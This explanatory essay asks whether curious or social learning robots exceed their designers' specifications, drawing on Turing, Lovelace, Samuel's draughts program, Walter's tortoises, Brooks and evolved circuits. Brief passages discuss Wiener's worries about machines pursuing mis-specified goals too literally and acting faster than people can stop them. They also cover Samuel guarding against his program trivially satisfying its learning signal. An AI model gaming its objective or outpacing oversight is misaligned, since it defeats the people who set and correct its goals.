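# Can robots with programmed curiosity and social behaviour go beyond what their designers specified?

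## What would count as going beyond the designer's specification?

Developmental robotics tries to build machines that learn over time, roughly as infants do, instead of starting with all their skills. Researchers give a robot a body, a few simple movements and some reason to explore, and then let it practise. Some of these robots have programmed curiosity, and others have social responses, such as turning towards a face, that encourage people to teach them. Michigan State University's *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence* describes a "developmental program" that starts to run at the robot's "birth" and must let the robot learn tasks the programmer did not know about when writing the program.

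Whether any robot has gone beyond what its designers specified depends on the criterion used, and people who disagree about it often use different criteria.

### What the designer fixes

A robot's behaviour depends on its experience and on the designer's specification, which is everything the designer fixes before the robot starts to run: its body, sensors, control program, learning rule (the procedure by which experience changes the program's stored numbers), and the signals it is meant to seek or avoid.

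*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reviews the Playground Experiments, which show where a designer's specification ends. Researchers put a four-legged robot on an infant's play mat with some objects and a second, "adult" robot. They gave the learner a set of basic movements, a program for predicting the consequences of its actions, and a reward for improving its predictions. The learner had to find out which movements caused which effects. The researchers also programmed the adult robot to imitate the learner's sounds whenever the learner looked at it while vocalising. The mat, the objects and the adult robot are not part of the learner's specification, but the researchers chose them too, so a sceptic should check the surroundings as well as the code for what the designers put there.

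A reward is a number that tells a learning system how good an outcome was, and that the system learns to increase. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often, though nobody has explained sitting to it. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for what such a system maximises. Written out term by term, the total *G* is:

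$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the next action, *r*₂ is the reward for the action after that, and so on. The number γ is above 0 and at most 1, and setting it below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward that comes three steps later counts about 73 per cent as much. The learner receives the rewards one at a time as it acts, without access to the function that computes them.

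A drive, by contrast, is an internal variable that the robot is built to keep within a range, and that pushes it to act when it leaves that range. Hunger is a familiar example, and battery charge is the usual one in robots. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) call a sufficiently charged battery one of the robot's "needs", and acknowledge that a need is the designer's purpose, hardwired into the robot.

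Explaining curiosity also requires the idea of prediction error, which is the difference between what a learner expected to sense and what it sensed. For example, someone who lifts a nearly empty milk carton, thinking it is full, feels a prediction error in their arm. A robot can compute this difference as a number and use it to calculate a reward.

Rewards of that kind are a form of intrinsic motivation. In psychology, this means doing something for its own sake. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of crosswords in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* In a robot, it means a reward computed from the robot's own learning or experience, such as novelty, rather than from success at an outside task. Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against confusing "intrinsic" with "internal". A child who does his homework because he dreams of a certain job has an internal but extrinsic motive, because the job is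 separate from the homework. Hunger is also internal and extrinsic, and it subsides after a meal, whereas the general tendency to explore is not a response to any bodily deficit.

Under their definition, a measure counts as intrinsic only if it ignores what the sensor readings mean, so a robot could be rewarded for seeking surprising situations of any kind but not for seeking food. A designer who writes such a reward therefore does not specify what the robot will find interesting. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* similarly describes intrinsic motivation as an engineered reward that makes no strong assumptions about which tasks the robot will learn.

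The most discussed version is learning progress, the rate at which a robot's prediction errors, or its failures at a goal, are falling. In the simplest form that *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes, the reward is the average error of the recent past minus the average error expected in the near future, so it is positive while the robot's predictions are improving. A robot listening to radio static gets no reward, because the noise never becomes more predictable. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the move from rewarding error to rewarding progress as a shift towards "what the agent is coming to understand".

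*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) explains that an intrinsic reward is part of the agent's learning algorithm. A person wrote that reward, so it is part of the robot's specification, just as the motors are, even though the word "intrinsic" suggests a motive that comes from the robot.

Finally, embodiment means having a physical or simulated body through which a system senses and changes its surroundings. A toddler can learn that a spoon makes a noise on a saucepan because she can grip the spoon, hit the pan and hear the result. A robot's designer chooses its body, which limits what the robot can discover but does not determine what it will discover within those limits.

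### A ball, a bell and four levels

A hypothetical robot arm is bolted to a table, with a ball and a bell within reach. It has a camera, a microphone and joint sensors. Its engineers wrote a predictor of what the camera and microphone will register after each movement, a rule for correcting the predictor when it is wrong, and a reward equal to learning progress. They included nothing about balls, bells or ringing in the code. The arm could go beyond its specification at four levels: behaviour, knowledge and skill, goals, and standards.

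Suppose the arm, sweeping sideways, catches the ball on its wrist and flicks it across the table. No engineer foresaw the movement, so the arm has gone beyond its specification in behaviour. This standard is easy to meet, because a loose screw or a burst of random motor commands would also produce movements that nobody foresaw. It also depends on the observer. Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, take the key property of an open-ended process to be that it keeps producing things an observer considers novel. An engineer with more patience or a better simulator might have foreseen the same flick from the same arm.

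To show that the arm learned something, researchers have to run it again with the ball in new places, because a recording of the flick is not enough. They need to check whether the predictor now predicts a ring when the ball rolls towards the bell, whether the arm can produce the ring reliably, and whether an identical arm with no practice fails. If so, the arm has gained knowledge and skill that its engineers did not supply. *DREAM Architecture* (2020) includes this level in its definition of open-ended learning, which is learning that continues to add new skills and goals without a fixed final task. Under this definition, the system must be able to learn a task when the designer knew neither the task nor the setting.

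Baldassarre and colleagues turn the idea into a measurement. The robot first explores freely. The experimenters then set it tasks drawn at random from all those a user might want done in that environment, and score it. The ideal settings θ of the robot's controller are the ones that make its average score *J* as high as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{g} p(g)\, S_{\theta}(g)$$

In this formula, *g* is a task, *p*(*g*) is the probability of drawing it, and *S* is the average score of a robot with settings θ on that task. This is a good test of what a robot has learned, but it cannot show what the robot was trying to do, because the experimenters assign every task in the scored phase.

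An arm may ring the bell all afternoon without having ringing as a goal. It is rewarded while its predictions about the bell improve, so it keeps ringing, and an onlooker would say that it likes the sound. Once it has learned to predict the bell, its predictions stop improving, the reward stops, and the arm moves on. Its program does not need to represent a rung bell as something to bring about. In their survey, Colas and colleagues distinguish goal-directed systems from those rewarded only for things like novelty or prediction error, which do not represent goals at all.

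*Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) defines a goal as a set of equally acceptable world states that an agent desires to achieve through its own action. Colas and colleagues write a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact description of the outcome and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. Suppose a robot arm uses a ball to ring a bell. If its goal is to ring the bell, the set contains every state in which the bell has just rung, wherever the ball ended up and whatever the temperature of the room. One can test whether the arm has this goal by gluing the ball to the table. If it does, it should look for another way to ring the bell, perhaps by hitting it with its gripper, and should register success when the bell sounds.

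Even then, the designer may have supplied the options. Rolf and Asada complain that in most robot work the designer handcrafts both the variable the robot controls and the mechanism that selects a goal. If the engineers had given the arm a menu of sounds to produce, including the bell, it would be choosing within a goal space (the set of all goals a robot can represent) that they had drawn up. An arm that formed its own description of ringing from what it had heard would have gone further. Colas and colleagues call learning systems that generate and pursue their own goals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end".

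Rolf and Asada exclude "increase reward" from their definition of a goal because no particular amount of reward would achieve it. We can therefore distinguish a robot's goals from its standard, which is the rule or signal it uses to rank outcomes and choose among goals. The arm may adopt ringing the bell as a goal because practising it brings learning progress. The goal is then new, but the arm chose it using the standard the engineers wrote.

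To go beyond the standards its designers specified, the arm would have to stop ranking outcomes by learning progress. For example, it might keep ringing the bell when it has nothing left to learn from it and an unfamiliar object is within reach, because it now ranks ringing above learning. But the same behaviour could have more ordinary explanations. Microphone noise could keep the estimate of learning progress above zero, or the program may pick some activities at random, as the Playground learner's did by design. Researchers would have to inspect the program to find out how it now ranks outcomes.

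Engineers can also write a rule for acquiring new standards. Baldassarre and colleagues describe robots that learn a "mission" from a user, such as having fruit sorted into different containers, and then look for particular goals that serve it. They add that a criterion hardwired by the designer guides how the robot learns the mission. The robot therefore learns its new standard under the guidance of a built-in one.

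A robot also need not reach the levels in order. An autotelic arm could adopt ringing the bell as a goal before it had learned how, and fail for a week. During that week it would have gone beyond its specification in goals but not yet in skill.

### Two meanings of autonomy

The phrase "autonomous robot" conflates some of these levels. Engineers usually mean task autonomy, the ability to carry out a given goal without help. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and act in pursuit of objectives without direct outside guidance. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) refers explicitly to a "given goal", and its example is a car that drives its passenger to a destination, which the passenger chooses.

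*Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) makes the same point with a robotic vacuum cleaner, whose autonomy consists in deciding when and where to vacuum in place of its owner, but not whether to vacuum at all. The paper also describes a scale from dependence on the system's design to independence from it, so engineers don't use the term uniformly. Still, a system can have high autonomy in this sense without gaining any choice over its goals. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) sets out five levels for software agents in supply chains. As the levels rise, the agent takes over executing tasks, then forming them, then breaking down goals and finally interpreting them, but the human owns the goal at every level.

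Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean goal autonomy, the capacity to choose one's own goals. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig calls the engineers' notion "oddly weak" compared with the philosophical one, the capacity to "give oneself the law". He holds that an agent with a predetermined and unchangeable goal lacks this capacity. He reports that most writers on the long-term prospects of AI think an artificial agent could never have it, because changing its final goal would work against that goal. He disagrees, but claims only that a fully autonomous machine is possible in principle, not that anyone could build one today.

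Totschnig's "final goal" is close to the "standard" in the ball-and-bell example, which makes his test hard to pass. An arm that takes up bell-ringing by itself has some goal autonomy, even if a person must hand it the ball each time. It would still fail his test as long as learning progress remained the fixed measure of everything it did. Whether choosing a goal makes that goal the arm's own is a separate dispute.

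### Two short answers

People often say that such robots only do what they were built to do. This may well be true if it means that the arm was built to seek learning progress, which is a claim about standards. But the engineers never specified that the arm should ring bells, so it is false to say that the arm was built to do that. The statement can also mean that everything the arm does follows from its program and its circumstances. That is a claim about rule-following in general, which Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing argued over a century apart. Even if the engineers wanted the arm to surprise them, their wish that it learn something did not include the fact that a ball can ring a bell.

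A robot that learns goes beyond its specification in knowledge and skill, provided that the tests come out as they should. It does not follow that the robot also acquires its own aims, though people tend to assume so. Oudeyer and colleagues argue that a robot capable of lifelong learning should be able to perform thousands of tasks, and that nobody can practically design a separate reward for each. They propose using one general reward for all of them. The designer then doesn't have to specify the tasks, but everything the robot learns depends on a single signal that the designer did specify. So even if the robot learns all those skills, someone who says that it only does what it was built to do is still right about the signal.

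## Does following a program rule out doing anything new?

The complaint that a machine can only do what its program tells it to do goes back to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, had published an account in French of Babbage's Turin lectures on the machine. Lovelace translated it and added long notes of her own, working closely with Babbage.

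In a widely quoted passage of *Notes by the Translator*, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), Lovelace warns against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine's powers and writes that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She says it can carry out any task that people know how to set it. In the longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she adds that its job is to help us make available what we already know. But she expected it to influence science indirectly, because people who rearrange a subject to suit a machine come to see that subject differently.

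Lovelace's remark combines the claim that the engine needs instructions, which is true of every computer, with the claim that whoever gives the instructions already knows what will come out. The second claim was false even of Babbage's design, because someone can tell a machine to multiply two twelve-digit numbers without knowing the answer.

It is also unclear how broadly Lovelace meant the remark. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who quoted it in 1949, thought it left open whether someone could build a machine that learns. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed with Hartree and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could have imitated any other machine that moves in definite steps from one state to the next. So if any digital computer can learn, the Analytical Engine could in principle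 have learned too. Lovelace's objection, if sound, therefore applies to every programmed machine, including a robot with a curiosity reward.

### Surprise and origination

Turing also considered the objection in another form, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him. He would hastily and wrongly assume that two points in a circuit had the same voltage, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result. He expected critics to say that his surprise was due to a creative act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

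Delacroix, in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, argues that Turing changed the subject when he answered Lovelace. She denied that the engine could originate anything, and he replied that it could surprise him. But surprise depends on what the observer failed to work out. A diner who adds up badly will be surprised by a correct bill. Delacroix separates trivial surprises like this from those that make people rethink something, and she points out that even a rainbow can cause the second kind, so we can feel wonder without anyone having originated anything.

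This criticism seems right, but Turing had a better argument on the same page. He argued that we don't see all the consequences of a fact as soon as we learn it, and he thought people who deny that machines can surprise us were assuming that we do. One of his own puzzles is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The question determines the answer, 81, but most readers will have to search for a while to find it. If working out consequences can yield knowledge, a machine that works them out can produce something its programmer didn't have, even though the program determined it.

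A more recent example is move 37, played in 2016 by AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. No expert had seen the value of such a move, and it forced them to reconsider their understanding of the game. Delacroix still does not count it as original, because it was one of the many legal moves and finding it took only what she calls operational autonomy, which a pupil who has mastered long division also has. In a longer essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), she explains that originating something takes creative autonomy, the ability to question and change rules or conventions while remaining intelligible to the people who share them.

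Her verdict on AlphaGo is compatible with the move being new and expressing knowledge no player had. She thinks AlphaGo fell short because it did not question the rules and expectations by which people judge a move. A program could fail to question those standards and still go well beyond its designers in behaviour and skill.

### The child machine

Turing's other reply concerns learning and does not depend on anyone being surprised. He estimated that at his own rate of programming, about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He proposed instead writing a much simpler program to simulate a child's mind, and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

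Part of the machine's education would use rewards and punishments. The builder would design it to be less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. Turing tried this on a machine of his own and taught it a few things, though he thought the method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He also wanted the machine to take instructions in some language, because he reasoned that a teacher who can only reward and punish can pass on no more information than the number of rewards and punishments.

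Turing argued that a machine's rules can change through learning even if its program describes everything it will ever do. In his account, the basic rules stay fixed, while learning changes a second set that holds only temporarily. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Congress can pass and repeal laws for two centuries under one constitution, and nobody could deduce those laws from the constitution alone.

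In the learning reply, a good part of what the child machine can do comes from its history, whereas in the voltage story everything came from the program and Turing's carelessness. Turing added that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the pupil, which he said makes Lovelace's formula look strange.

A sceptic can object that the teacher has replaced the programmer. If a person supplies every lesson and decides what to reward, the machine still gets its ideas from a person. To answer this objection, someone would have to show a machine learning something that neither its programmer nor a teacher had told it.

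### What Samuel's draughts program learned

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, came close to showing that a machine following a program can do something new. In 1959 he reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play draughts (checkers) better than the person who wrote its program.

The program looked a few moves ahead, gave each resulting position a score, and worked backwards to the best move on the assumption that the opponent would always choose what was worst for it. The scoring rule, or evaluation function, was a sum:

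$$V = A + w_1 t_1 + w_2 t_2 + \cdots + w_{16} t_{16}$$

*V* is the score of a position and *A* is the machine's advantage in pieces. Each term *t* compares the two sides on some feature of the board, such as how freely their pieces can move, and its weight *w* sets how much that feature counts and in whose favour. Samuel wrote 38 such terms, of which 16 were in use at any time and 22 were in reserve.

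He did not know the right weights, or even whether some features were good or bad for the side that had them. The program adjusted the weights by comparing its earlier scores with later ones. Suppose it scores a position at +4, then looks ahead after its next move and calculates +10. The earlier score was too low, so the terms that had favoured the program probably deserved more weight. The program kept a record of how well each term's sign agreed with the sign of these errors, gave the term with the strongest record the largest weight, and scaled the others to match. If a term's record turned negative, the program reversed the term's sign. A term that repeatedly had the weakest record went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the next one in line replaced it.

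For much of its training, the program played against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted the weights in its scoring rule after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta was given Alpha's scoring rule. When Alpha had failed too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to move it away from a scoring rule that had stopped improving.

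In the first series of 28 games, Alpha started with sixteen arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weights, and played extremely badly. At least twenty different terms held the largest weight during the series, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Some fairly good amateurs who played it after the fourteenth game called it tricky but beatable, and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. But it never learned conventional openings, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against a lone king in a double corner.

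The strength of Samuel's checkers program is easy to overstate. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, it won a single publicised game against Robert Nealey in 1962, and people later exaggerated the achievement. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), a draft epilogue to the project, Samuel called the program's improvement more a triumph of brute speed than a sign of merit in the method. But the original claim was only that the program came to beat its author, which is enough to show that a program can acquire knowledge its author lacks.

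On the four levels, the program went beyond its specification in behaviour, since it played moves and whole styles of opening that Samuel had not chosen. It also did so in knowledge and skill, because it learned weights that neither he nor the program had at the start. But his list of terms limited what it could learn. If no term or combination of terms captured an important feature of the board, the program could never learn that the feature mattered. Samuel wanted it to invent its own terms but found no satisfactory way to make it do so, and in the 1983 draft he described its expert knowledge as "filtered through this programmer".

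Samuel described the lesser terms as intermediate goals on the way to the larger ones. The program promoted and demoted these terms, but it selected them from a list he supplied, and he also set the aim of winning.

It is harder to say whether the program acquired a new standard. The evaluation function is a rule for ranking outcomes, and the program rewrote most of it, but it could not change the term for piece advantage. Samuel fixed the sign of that term himself and called it one of the instructions that define the machine's task. With the sign reversed, the program would learn to play better "give-away" draughts, where the aim is to lose one's pieces. Samuel also kept the term fixed because the program adjusted its weights to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones. It could have achieved perfect agreement by giving every position the same score, such as the number of squares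 on the board. The learned weights were a standard of a kind, but the program derived them from a fixed standard and could not use them to override it.

### Wiener against Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued against the view that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he drew on draughts programs like Samuel's to argue that machines can and do "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He acknowledged that the list of factors these programs considered might be rigid, but reported that people who had played against them found originality in both their tactics and the detailed weighting of their strategy.

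Wiener's main worry was that people could lose control of machines. He argued that even if people can always work out eventually how a machine reached its decision, they will be too late to stop it if this takes them longer than the machine takes to act. He added that programmers lose sight of many of the stages by which a learning machine reaches its conclusions, so they may not realise that they need to stop it.

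Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Malfunctions aside, he says, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions it derives from those by following the programmer's rules. He says that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

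Samuel's claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is odd coming from the man who wrote the draughts program. If it is about knowledge, it is false of his own program, because he had said in print that he did not know the correct signs and weights, so he can't have put them in. The claim fits the program very well if it is about intentions, since every preference the program formed about mobility or the centre of the board served the goals Samuel had set, which were to gain a piece advantage and win.

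Wiener's examples don't really contradict him on that point. One is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles he can't sell. Another is a war machine trained on a game whose scoring rule doesn't match what the country wants, so it wins on points while the country is destroyed. Each machine pursues the goal it was given more literally than anyone intended, but neither has a will of its own. Wiener comes closer to disagreeing when he compares machines to slaves and says that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, but he gives no example of a machine that shows this.

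Two decades later, Samuel disagreed with Wiener just as strongly. In comments he drafted on Wiener's earlier work, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "almost paranoid" and cited Wiener's own earlier view against them. Wiener had written in 1952 that the danger in machines was that they embodied our own stupidities and shortcomings, not that they had an independent will, and Samuel thought this was still true.

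Wiener was right that a learning machine can surpass its maker in skill and speed, and Samuel was right that his program's only aims were those he gave it and those it derived from them. Each could have accepted the other's point without giving up anything important.

### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test that was meant to take Lovelace's demand for origination seriously. They objected to Turing's conversation test because it encourages programmers to write tricks that fool the judge. In the Lovelace Test, the judge is in effect the machine's own designer. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

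1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output is not a hardware fluke, and comes from a process the machine can repeat.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it by appealing to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

The test is based on the sensible idea that a designer deserves the credit for a story if she can trace it back to the plot rules and phrases she typed in. It also improves on Turing's criterion of surprise, because a designer who was surprised only because she was careless can go back and work out what happened.

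Samuel's program would fail the third condition. It regularly printed out its leading terms with their records, and he could have explained any move by listing the positions it had considered and the scores it gave them. Yet it had learned things he didn't know. The condition is flawed because a designer can explain a result afterwards without having supplied the knowledge behind it.

Trained neural networks raise the opposite problem. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good enough. Large networks have billions of them. The designers can print every one and repeat every multiplication, and in that sense they can explain any output at all, so no network would ever pass. But they often can't say in terms a person could follow why those numbers lead to this answer.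 If that is the kind of explanation the test requires, networks pass it all the time. (Turing had foreseen machines like this. He wanted his definition of a machine to include those whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how they work, because they arrived at them largely by experiment.)

A program can pass the test with an output that nobody would call original. Imagine a network that sorts photographs of pets and labels one particular cat a dog. It makes the same mistake every time, so the mistake is not a fluke, and its designers cannot explain it. The mistake meets all three conditions. A year later, a colleague discovers that the network was reacting to the carpet. The network no longer passes because someone can now explain the mistake, even though the photograph, the network and the label have not changed.

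The Lovelace Test detects whether a machine is opaque to its designers, so the result can change as their understanding improves, even if the machine stays the same. Circuits that engineers have evolved by trial and error and cannot fully explain are opaque in the same way. A better way to find out whether a machine has learned something its designers did not supply is to compare it with an untrained copy on problems that neither has met, as one would with the robot arm and the bell. The result of that comparison does not depend on whether anyone understands how the machine works.

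### What is left of the objection

A program can determine a result that its author has never worked out, and a learning program's results also depend on experiences that its author may never have had. Lovelace's objection therefore fails if it means that a machine can't do or know anything new because a program determines what it does. If physical causes determine what people do, anyone who thinks determination alone rules out originality must say the same about people, and that is an argument about free will in general.

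Samuel's version is much harder to answer. His program could change its weights, swap its terms and beat him, but it was still playing to win because he had told it to. The same applies to Turing's child machine, since somebody has to decide which signals count as reward and which as punishment. Turing imagined that the machine would produce some of its own working rules, such as preferring whichever of two methods had proved quicker, but Samuel would have called those subsidiary too.

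Samuel's formula is harder to apply to curious robots than to his draughts program. Samuel wanted the program to win at draughts, so it is natural to say that its smaller aims were his as well. A robot arm that starts ringing a bell because this brings learning progress has also derived its goal by its engineers' rules, but calling that goal theirs is much less natural, since they had no bell in mind.

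## What can a body and its surroundings add to the program?

A robot's program determines how it responds to each sensor reading, but the readings depend on the robot's body, what is nearby and what the robot has just done. The same program can therefore produce quite different behaviour in a heavier body or in a room with a mirror, so someone could read every line of it and still not know everything the robot will do.

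### Walter's tortoises

In 1949 W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he described as tortoises. He wanted to know whether complex behaviour needs many brain cells or only a few with rich connections. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* reprints Walter's reasoning that even two cells, A and B, allow seven patterns: neither is active, only A is active, only B is active, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other.

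Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, describes a machine with two receptors, two nerve cells and two effectors. The "nerve cells" were miniature valves (vacuum tubes) that amplified the signal from the first receptor, a photocell. The photocell sat on the steering column and always faced the same way as the single front wheel. The second receptor was a switch that closed when something pushed the shell or the floor sloped steeply. The effectors were motors, one to drive the front wheel and one to turn the steering column round and round in one direction.

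The tortoise had no stored program, but its wiring amounted to four rules:

| Condition | Driving motor | Steering motor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed | Wanders in loops while the photocell scans the room |
| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Heads roughly towards the light |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Contact or steep slope | Alternates between half and full | Alternates between full and half | Butts, turns and recoils until free, ignoring any light |

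Walter had also connected a small lamp to the steering motor to show when the motor was running. In front of a mirror, the photocell picked up the lamp's reflection, so the steering motor stopped and the lamp went out. With the reflection gone, the motor restarted and the lamp came back on. The tortoise jigged about as this cycle repeated. Something similar happened when two tortoises met. Each headed for the other's lamp, but its own lamp then went out, leaving the other with nothing to head for. They repeatedly approached and lost each other, and if their shells touched, the fourth rule made them back off.

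None of the rules in Walter's robot tortoises is about mirrors or other tortoises. Walter thought that the mirror behaviour, if seen in an animal, might pass for evidence of "some degree of self-awareness", as quoted in Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*. But the wiring fully explains the behaviour without self-awareness, so the behaviour is better evidence of how easily an observer can misjudge what is inside a machine.

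It is also unclear how well the tortoises performed. Holland examined long-exposure photographs in which candles on the robots' backs traced their paths. In the surviving mirror photograph, the candle is much brighter than the lamp and doesn't go out. The path looks more like repeated approaches and bumps than the dance Walter described. The Science Museum's *Tortoises and Turing* describes a day when the tortoises were so unresponsive that Turing's friend Robin Gandy joked that Elmer had general paralysis of the insane.

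The tortoises' "hunger" came from a quirk of the circuit. As the battery ran down, the amplifier weakened, so a lamp that had repelled a freshly charged tortoise now attracted it. Walter put such a lamp in a hutch with a charger, so that a tortoise would enter when its battery was low and leave once it was charged. Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked, but the principle is sound. It gives the robot something like a need for food, although no part of the wiring measures the battery.

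Someone with the circuit diagram might have predicted all this, but only if they also knew about the mirror, the second tortoise and the ageing battery.

### Brooks's robots without central models

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made this dependence on the surroundings a design principle. Earlier robots such as Shakey kept a symbolic description of the room, used it to plan, and then moved. Whenever the room changed, the program had to revise the description, and Shakey was very slow.

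Brooks argued that a robot's stored description of a room is always incomplete and goes out of date as soon as something moves. A robot with sensors can instead check the room itself whenever it needs to, an idea he summed up as "the world is its own best model". He concluded that a robot can do without a central model if it has many simple behaviours, each connecting sensors fairly directly to motors.

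Herbert, a robot built by Brooks's group, wandered around the MIT laboratory collecting empty drink cans. It used about fifteen such behaviours and kept no sensor information for more than two seconds. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) explains how the behaviours worked together without exchanging messages. One drove Herbert up to a can but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Each behaviour changed the robot's situation, and that change set off the next behaviour.

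The argument is convincing for tasks in which everything the robot needs to know is in front of it. But Herbert could not have gone back for a can it had passed five minutes earlier in another room. Rafiee and Sutton's *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats Brooks's slogan to support a weaker conclusion, that no internal model can capture the whole world and so an agent must keep interacting with it. A robot with a model can do that too. Such models are now mainstream, and *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes modelling the world in its definition of the field.

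Herbert also shows that this kind of design may add little beyond the first level. Its path through the offices was unplanned, but Brooks's group had written its behaviours for collecting cans, and it learned nothing from collecting them. It also did not represent a collected can as a state to bring about, so it had no goal under the definition that Colas and colleagues use.

### Physical systems that used more than they were given

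Walter and Brooks chose their robots' sensors, but in a few other experiments, physical devices came to depend on influences that nobody had designed them to detect.

Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, demonstrated one in 1958. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* discusses it alongside his sound-driven light show and his machine for training keyboard operators. Bird and Layzell describe the device in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* as a dish of ferrous sulphate solution containing small platinum electrodes fed by a limited supply of current. Threads of iron grew between the electrodes where the current was strongest. Iron conducts better than the solution, so a thread that carried current drew more of it and survived, while threads without current dissolved.

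Pask could connect some electrodes to an output and reward the device by raising its current supply, which let more threads grow. He did not specify the threads' shape. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the solution's chemistry all affected their growth, so any of these could act as an input. In about half a day, Pask trained the dish to distinguish a tone of 50 hertz (cycles per second) from one of 100 hertz, though it contained no microphone. He also grew a system that detected magnetism and another that responded to acidity. The dish developed its own way of detecting sound, but Pask chose to give it more current for telling tones apart.

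Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly tests a population of candidates and makes altered copies of the best. In Thompson (1997), *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, the candidates were circuits on a chip with logic cells that software can reconnect. He used a square of 100 cells, described each circuit by a string of 1,800 bits, and started with fifty random strings. A successful circuit had to give one steady voltage for a 1-kilohertz tone and a different one for a 10-kilohertz tone.

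This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. The computer loaded every candidate onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order, and gave it a score *F*:

$$F \propto \left|\, k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \,\right|$$

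Here *i* is the output voltage added up over one tone, *S*₁ is the set of five slow tones, and *S*₁₀ is the set of five fast ones. The score is high when the average output differs greatly between the two sets. Thompson adjusted the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. An earlier version of the score, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed.

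None of the first fifty circuits showed any ability at the task. After about 4,100 generations the best one had no visible faults, and the whole run took two to three weeks. Thompson then held cells at fixed values to find which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when they were fixed. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Chip designers try to keep such effects out of their calculations. Thompson's score depended on what the real chip did, so any effect that improved the output could survive.

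The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the roughly ten-degree range of temperatures it had been exposed to, but made errors when Thompson heated or cooled it further. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another hundred generations produced a circuit that worked perfectly there. The circuit processed the tones by means that no engineer had designed, but it had not acquired a new sense, since Thompson had provided the input for them.

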